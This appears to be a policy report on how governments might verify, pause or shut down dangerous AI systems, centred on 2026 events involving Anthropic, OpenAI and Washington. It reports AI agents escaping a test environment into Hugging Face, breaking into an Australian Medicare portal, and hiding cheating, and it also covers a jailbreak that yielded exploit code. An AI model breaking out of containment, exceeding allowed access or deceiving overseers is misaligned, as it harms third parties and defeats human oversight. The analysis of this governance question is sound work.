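The draft partly makes up for this by letting a member act alone. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but could not condemn an attack by the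 United States or China without that country's vote.

Between the two leading powers, the treaty would still depend on deterrence by sabotage. It would make that deterrence somewhat safer, because each side would know from the written limits what might provoke an attack, and the public statement might help keep any fighting from spreading. Smaller countries would be in a much weaker position, since they could not block inspections of their sites that Washington and Beijing jointly ordered.

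The draft treaty treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues want force to be available even against governments that sincerely but wrongly believe such a system would do good. This avoids an argument about evidence, but only with states that had already accepted the limits. A country outside the treaty would have made no promise to tolerate an attack and could treat it as an act of war.

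Under the draft agreement, a member could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Nobody could safely force a nuclear power to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a stronger option, which they left out of the draft, of installing switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. A rival could then stop a suspect system without bombing anything or needing the host's consent at the time. But it could also disable the host's computers during a crisis, and defence ministries would almost certainly object.

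The draft restricts the training of new models but lets people keep using current ones, so it does least about a suspect system that already exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, by more intrusive means. In November 2025 they thought that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will to do so did not exist.

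### What inspectors could check

A host that agreed to a pause, or wanted to show that its system was behaving, would need to prove its claims without revealing its secrets. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm two things: that the host has described its declared work accurately, and that it is doing no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for the harder task of checking that nobody is doing forbidden research. The table combines the main ideas from that list with those of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

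| Source of evidence | What inspectors would do | What they could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Read secure logs from the chips or tap the data passing between them | Which programs and models the chips ran | Needs more research, since a determined state could probably still cheat |
| Data centres | Count chips, install cameras and compare power use with declared work | Whether chips stay in place and whether declared work accounts for their time | Counting could start at once, but the power comparison needs research |
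| People | Interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and station auditors in laboratories | Whether a project is hidden or a declaration is false | Interviews and whistleblower schemes are largely ready, but may not catch everyone |
| Records | Review code, research plans and accounts of experiments | Whether a known laboratory is doing forbidden research | Keeping records is simple, but automated code review is hard to make reliable |

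An inspection reveals little if the inspectors see only the result. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe a method that would work roughly as follows:

1. The host records every job that its chips run.
2. The inspectors pick some of these jobs, and a small separate cluster of computers runs parts of them again. Both sides have secured this cluster so that nothing can leak out.
3. The cluster reports only whether the results match the host's records.
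4. Power meters or other sensors show roughly how much work the data centre did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, there was not enough computing time left for a large secret project.

Inspectors could test a model in a similar way. A protected area of the chip would run only test software that both sides had approved, so the inspectors would see the scores but not the model. Scher suggests that an AI system could also help with inspections by reading all of a laboratory's code and reporting only possible violations. However, the laboratory might trick that system, or the system might sabotage the check, so inspectors could rely on this method only if they already had an AI system they could trust.

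Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower schemes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but that states could probably get around the chip-based methods until there is substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most methods need years of research. One exception may be a tamper-resistant device attached to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. They argue that visits to data centres could often replace the missing technology in the meantime. In June 2026 Scher still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that needed significant research.

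Hidden sites are the biggest difficulty. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Whistleblowers may also become less helpful, because a secret project will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

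Checking that a host had switched off a particular model would be harder than checking that it was not training a new one. Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas a copy of a finished model can run on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart suggest making it very difficult for a model's files to leave the data centre, then closely monitoring that site. A host would have to do this before the dispute began, because afterwards it could not prove that no copy had already left.

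A host that believed its system was safe would have the best reason to accept these checks, since it would expect to pass. Inspectors could use them to establish whether the host had isolated the system, or whether the model it gave them was the one its ministries were using. But an honest host could unknowingly pass every check with a misaligned model, because secure hardware can prove that a model passed a test but not that the test was a good one.

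None of the methods can get inspectors into a country that refuses to admit them. If the host is a nuclear power with a veto, the methods can only make inspection easier to accept, by limiting what inspectors see. Only whistleblowers and foreign intelligence agencies can supply evidence without the host's permission. The draft treaty therefore offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Why a long pause gets harder to check

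Checks that are good enough at the start of a pause may become inadequate later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a following country that agree to stop making their AI more capable. Either could secretly start again, so each needs enough time to discover a violation and catch up before the other gains a decisive advantage.

In the model, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheating follower could catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

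As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need closer and more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making. The agreement could last 25.5 months if each country also did safety research that the other could verify, because cooperation would then be worth more to them.

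These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspections also reveal military secrets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, an agreement could fail sooner or never start. Rivals with equal computing power would also have less time. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

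This is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. It matters much less for a request to suspend one model for a few months.

### Promises not to dominate

Foreign governments may want a system shut down because they fear the host state rather than the system itself. To reassure them, Patell and Guest look for a way to make a government keep its word once it no longer has to.

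In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise holds only if a government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominating its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 from domination and lose 20 in reputation by breaking its promise. It would break the promise as soon as it could. Spending money in advance to look peaceful does not help, because the government would still gain 100 by breaking its word, whatever it had already spent. An aggressive government would also willingly spend 20 if this persuaded its rivals not to attack first.

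A deposit is more promising, because the government would lose it by attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But with very powerful AI, the United States might be able to take them back by force.

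This arrangement could also help with a misaligned system, although Patell and Guest do not propose it for that purpose. If a suspect model ran only on chips abroad, the country that held them could switch it off without asking the developer's government. That country would have to be able to resist American pressure, which rules out many of the obvious candidates. The arrangement would also fail if even one copy of the model were kept in the developer's own country.

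Patell and Guest also list measures that the United States could begin sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could insist on earlier notice of covert operations, and the Pentagon could stop hiding AI weapons programmes from most members of Congress. Each of these measures would be weak on its own. The most extreme proposals are weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

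All of these promises concern what the host intends to do. A host that believes its system is safe can promise in good faith not to attack anyone, and the system may still do harm the host never intended. A misaligned model might also ignore a rule about sovereignty, since developers still cannot make models follow such rules reliably.

Stronger guarantees could even make misalignment worse. To convince rivals that later models would keep the same rule, developers would have to make the behaviour of a model and its successors very hard to change. Patell and Guest warn that this would suppress the ability to modify a system's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. A government that had reassured its rivals this way would then find it harder to repair a fault in its system.

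Neither the veto nor nuclear weapons would block these promises, because states make them voluntarily. Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with nuclear powers, since a war to prevent domination would be most destructive between them. In a dispute over a shutdown, the most useful promise might come from the host's rival, because a host that trusted its rival not to exploit a pause would have less to lose by switching its system off. Patell and Guest leave open how two countries could make such promises to each other.

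## The United States restricts its own developers, 2026

Most of these proposals assume that a government wants its AI system to keep running. In 2026 the American government twice acted against Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, citing national security both times. The pressure to act came first from the Pentagon and then from another American company.

"National security" can cover at least three aims: stopping foreigners from misusing a system, keeping an advantage over rivals, and preventing loss of control. A government that mainly feared loss of control would want roughly the same things as foreigners worried about the system, but one that mainly feared misuse or losing its lead might restrict who can use the system and leave it running.

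### A contract dispute at the Pentagon

Defence staff liked Claude Gov, Anthropic's product for government, because it was easy to use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent weeks negotiating a new contract with the Pentagon. He wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

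After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

The Pentagon issued two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). A federal court in California blocked one in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

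In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the designation was unlawful. OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept the label anyway, possibly because the other designation had gone to a different court. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

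The Pentagon wanted to use a leading model for anything the law allowed, so the desire for an advantage comes closest to explaining its side of the dispute. Concern about misuse by foreigners played no visible part. Anthropic raised the concern closest to loss of control when it sought to keep Claude out of weapons that operate without human involvement.

The episode is mixed evidence on whether a state would shield its own AI system. Trump ordered agencies to give up a system their staff relied on, which governments are expected to find difficult. But he did so because the developer wanted more limits on the system. A developer that found a fault in its model and tried to withdraw it from military networks might meet the same hostility.

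### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer networks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

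Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what followed as a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

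Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully keep using both. But the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

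Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that unauthorised access to restricted models was another reported reason.

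Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so officials could repeat the test. If the result is correct, the order did little to keep this ability from China.

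Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June and withdrew them on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

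The letter supports the aim of stopping foreign misuse. Lutnick gave the same kind of reason for ending the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Nobody in the government has suggested on record that either model had aims of its own or that Anthropic could not stop it.

The order of the exemptions also suggests that officials wanted to keep an advantage. The letter of 26 June let chosen American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, resume using Mythos 5, which had more dangerous abilities and fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable for four more days. This order makes sense if officials wanted defenders to repair American networks before rivals had a similar model, but it would be strange if they thought Mythos 5 might escape control.

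### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a much milder order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer networks. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

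Trump's stated purposes were to protect American networks, keep adversaries from stealing American technology and maintain "global AI dominance". The text clearly addresses foreign misuse and American advantage but does not mention loss of control. A deceptive model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the category. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting it from attack.

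A partial exception came three days later, when Trump told agencies in a memorandum on AI for national security that the systems they adopt must be "steerable, and controllable". This gives defence officials a reason to reject a system they cannot direct. But in the same memorandum he told the agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Because the memorandum concerns the government's own purchases, it does not assign anyone to check whether a model on a company's computers is misaligned.

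Amodei, who headed the company that Lutnick was about to restrict, had wanted more than this. In an essay that June, he called for compulsory outside testing in four areas, including loss of control, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He asked for the state to have the power to block a dangerous model, but under agreed rules and with protection against political favouritism.

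It soon became doubtful how voluntary the new system was. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names officials knew. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "short-term step". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government had just cut off a competitor's best product, so the developer had a strong reason to agree to the request.

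### OpenAI's models leave a test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident much closer to loss of control. The company had been testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Meta reported in August that its AI had also hacked another company.

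Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, reject news organisations' description of OpenAI's models as having gone rogue. OpenAI had told the models to find complex routes through a computer system, and they did so. In their view, the failures were human, because OpenAI's staff turned off safeguards and did not seal the environment properly.

That account of the cause is fair, but it is less reassuring about the danger. OpenAI's staff did not want the models to break into another company, and a model that reaches its goal in ways its operators would forbid is hard to trust with anything important. Still, a poorly isolated test environment is weaker evidence of loss of control than a system that resists being switched off. A foreign government could reasonably have demanded to see the records, and OpenAI could reasonably have replied that the remedy was better isolation.

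The American government is not known to have responded with anything like the June letter. On 5 August the journalist Patrick Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders cannot tell whether those measures were strict. Officials had publicly cut off Fable 5, which had misbehaved only when Amazon's researchers prompted it to, but they dealt privately with a company whose models had entered somebody else's computers.

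Part of the explanation may be legal. Export law covers what leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, and OpenAI's models were in an internal test. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 come shortly before a model's release, which would be too late to prevent an escape during earlier testing. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more generally that governments focus on the terms on which companies release models and pay too little attention to how companies run and contain them. California's 2025 law is a partial exception because it covers internal use, but it does not let the state inspect the tests.

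### What the law allows Washington to do

Congress has not passed a law that plainly lets an agency order a developer to switch off a dangerous model. Officials have to adapt powers meant for other purposes, and the June letter shows how broadly those powers may be applied.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company, immediately and without public comment, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, which the department had apparently never used before, was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about items that may reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, using that rule to require a licence for every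 foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

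The government could have replied that foreign companies can question a model millions of times and train their own model on the answers, so access may give away part of the technology. The essay in *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because under the same rules, giving a foreigner the finished, machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another argument, that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled "technology". That might justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use would be harder to justify, and the case for it would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked.

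Rozenshtein thought the framework was plausible on its face and applied best to weights. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them. But it would have stopped foreign employees from working on the model, possibly including people needed to repair it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that a ban on foreigners excludes most of the leading laboratories' engineers, but their figure of up to 70 per cent is for foreign-born technical staff, many of whom may be citizens or permanent residents.

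One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A company that expects to get its products back within days has little reason to spend months in court, so the government can use a legally doubtful power effectively if it does so briefly. Lutnick had also threatened criminal penalties for disobedience.

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest after he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The Treasury already uses this power to stop Americans from supplying some cloud services to Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the power, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers fall under that exclusion.

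These powers would work better for keeping a company in the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a developer trying to leave would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. The government could forbid the export of the chips, and a company could not smuggle out millions of them unnoticed. It could also use the emergency law to freeze funds and block the transfer of weights, and could press foreign chipmakers and banks not to help. It could do all of this without a vote in Congress. Nationalising the company would be harder, since the president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired.

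A developer that disagreed with the US government about a suspect model could therefore not easily move it to a country that welcomed foreign inspectors, or send those inspectors a copy. The government would have more legal difficulty stopping the model from running. Export and emergency law both require a foreign connection, so neither would fit well if the model ran on computers in Virginia for American users only. The government would need the company's agreement, a new law, or a judge willing to interpret existing law very broadly.

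### Who may examine the models

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments soon arose over British testers.

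It is reasonable for the National Security Agency to keep its test questions secret, and perhaps the results. An attacker who knew exactly what the agency tests for would learn which abilities it had found most dangerous, and a developer with the same knowledge could train a model to pass. But these are poor reasons to hide which models the framework covers and what a developer must agree to.

Critics objected to the same practice in June, when nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rasser argues that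 without a trusted process, one company's unchecked claims can determine what happens to another's product, and proposes a statutory security review agency whose findings allies could eventually recognise.

EFF, a digital-rights group, saw the sanctions as punishment of one company that had resisted the government. Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken that view slightly, because they suggest that officials had begun to worry about any model with strong hacking ability, regardless of who built it.

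One could read these events as proof that the United States can and will stop its own systems, and that it need not wait for certainty about misalignment to do so. Officials acted within about a day, on disputed evidence, against two of the most capable models in the country, and accepted losses for an American company that was preparing to go public. In *AI 2027*, the fictional committee has far more alarming evidence and hesitates for weeks.

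But June was an easy test of that willingness. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, whereas the ministers in RAND's European exercises hesitated because their own government had promoted the developer. Competitors' models remained available, so the country still had advanced AI. The letter also did not require Anthropic to stop running any model, and American staff could lawfully have kept using both. No comparable order became public when OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

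The documents better fit another reading, that Washington was taking control of who may use and examine American models. Lutnick's letter shut out allied governments as well as China, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly warned other leaders that it showed the danger of relying on American models. American officials were to run the classified tests, help choose the trusted partners and receive early access to Anthropic's models, while foreign governments had no guaranteed role.

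That control has not ended cooperation. In July the American testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot was about to let anyone download. A joint report on an unreleased American model would be much better evidence that the US government was willing to share what it knew.

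## Foreign governments ask for controls and Washington answers, September to December 2026

By early December 2026 no government had publicly demanded that another government shut down a named AI system, so none had refused such a demand. Four episodes in September and October came closest. Australia complained after an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website. More than 20 national leaders called for binding safety measures, which the United States did not support. The UN Security Council discussed how people might lose control of AI. The White House asked two companies to keep their newest models from British testers, and in October it reportedly dropped the request.

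Most of the governments asking for controls were American allies. Washington has less reason to worry about Britain or Australia stealing a model or exploiting a pause than about China doing so, which makes the allies' requests safer to grant. It can also refuse them with few consequences, because neither country has a leading AI system to suspend in return and both rely on the United States for defence.

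### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was working on a research task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

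OpenAI later told Australian officials that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs, but took another four weeks to tell Australia. On 10 September it wrote to a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days, by which time three months had passed since the intrusion.

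Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl within about two days, but Australia's security agencies learned of the OpenAI incident only when the company wrote to them. They depended entirely on OpenAI, which had taken nearly two months to find the incident in its own records. The American government could have warned Australia promptly only if it had been monitoring OpenAI's tests more closely than OpenAI was.

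Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, after telephoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he expressed "extreme concern" and said the company had taken far too long to report the incident. That article dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents and *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) confirm that it happened in June. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had missed the intrusion.

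OpenAI had offered in its first email to brief officials and supply evidence. It gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. Staff in Canberra also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which suggests the company was not trying to keep it secret.

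Australia directed its complaints at OpenAI. It did not publicly ask Washington to intervene or to stop the model, and the American government made no public reply. Australia had little reason to ask for more, because OpenAI was cooperating and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. Of the five steps of shielding, the episode reached only the first, withholding information, and even that delay was OpenAI's. The 1986 convention would have obliged the United States to report a reactor accident, but no treaty obliged it to report this incident, so it could leave an ally uninformed without ever making a decision to do so.

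Marles called the agent's behaviour "misaligned". He compared the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed without being asked. OpenAI agreed that its models "took actions we did not intend". But the agent was still doing its assigned research, though by means its operators would have forbidden, and there is no sign that it resisted being stopped. A demand to shut it down would have been out of proportion to the harm.

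In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes that Australia would have assumed a deliberate attack if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company. Nobody suggests that Washington ordered this intrusion, and Alpert expects the alliance to shape Australia's response. Participants in RAND's exercises also distinguished an enemy's attack from an AI system nobody controls, but they needed to know which one they faced. A host state accused by a rival would have to prove that its system had acted on its own, which would mean admitting that it had lost control.

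Alpert also describes a mistake that gave the United States its own reason to distrust such systems. In September an AI-generated intelligence assessment led American forces to prepare to intercept a ship in the Middle East that they believed was carrying Chinese nuclear weapon components. Officials investigated and found that a chatbot had invented the report. The error was not misalignment, but it shows how a faulty system could harm the state that uses it by causing a conflict with another nuclear power.

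### Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's answer

On 12 September, while Australian officials were still investigating OpenAI's email, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay asking for much of what foreign governments wanted. He called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears behind it overblown.

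President Trump replied on Truth Social that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. He added that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei.

A president who sincerely believed the danger was a hoax would keep a suspect system running no matter how large the possible losses, unless foreign governments changed that belief or offered something worth more than the system. But Trump's post may be a poor guide to how his administration would act. In June, his officials had cut off two of Anthropic's models within about a day, on disputed evidence of a much smaller danger.

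Trump also used the post to warn developers. Amodei had asked them to restrain themselves, which they could do without the government's permission, and Trump reminded them that the government could punish them. A company that wanted to withdraw a suspect model might hesitate if it expected the president to treat caution as disloyalty. Alpert notes that some people suspected Amodei of promoting Anthropic before its planned sale of shares. That would be a reason to doubt his motives, but it has little bearing on whether outside evaluators should see the models.

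Roytburg reports that just before the UN General Assembly met, over 20 national leaders, most of them European, called for binding rules to make advanced AI safe, because it might develop faster than people learned to control it. Neither the United States nor China supported the call. Without those two countries, binding measures could cover access to the European market but not the laboratories where companies build most of the strongest models.

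Trump answered in his speech to the Assembly on 22 September, calling international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said the people predicting human extinction from AI were the same ones who had raised the alarm about climate change, and that he would not hold back a technology more important than the industrial revolution. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) connects his position with the effort to beat China in developing AI.

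Trump refused restrictions, the third step of shielding, as general policy. He went further than the United States had in 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris declaration, because he now rejected the principle that other countries should have a say. However, the leaders had asked for rules covering all advanced AI and had not presented evidence about one system. Rejecting such rules does a president no immediate harm, but ignoring records of a particular model attacking an ally's hospitals would be much harder to defend, both at home and abroad.

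The administration preferred promises that companies made to Washington. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a self-regulation agreement that AI companies signed with Trump presiding, and reports that Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. On 9 October, though, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) took this as a sign that his opposition to binding requirements was weakening. A duty to report incidents to the American government would not by itself have gotten Australia its warning any sooner.

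### The Security Council session

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, the Security Council met to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. It was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

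Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He said such actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". The Council also heard from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into. Hugging Face's investigators had counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached real third-party systems during tests.

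Bengio acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forced them to go on, saying that their own choices had created the race and that they could slow down.

The requests that day varied widely in how much a host state would have to do. The last column below gives a rough assessment of each.

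| Speaker | Main request | What a host state might have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI | A regulator that can refuse permission, which could be the host's own |
| Dario Amodei | No use of AI to build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse | Checks on its models that other countries can trust |
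| Sam Altman | Safeguards agreed by the world's countries, with power over AI spread beyond one company or country | Limits on its own lead |
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | One set of global safety standards, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027 | Shared rules, with no obvious means of enforcing them |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | International regulation, as with atomic energy | Possibly inspections, if the IAEA is the model |

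None of these requests was for the Council to stop a particular model. Amodei's was the closest to a request for inspection, because other countries cannot verify what a model can do without some access to it or to trustworthy test results. Bengio's could be mild or severe, depending on who issued the licences. If each country issued its own, Washington would still decide whether an American system ran, but an international licence would let other countries stop it.

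Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, refused on behalf of the United States. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him telling the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure. He told allies that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits.

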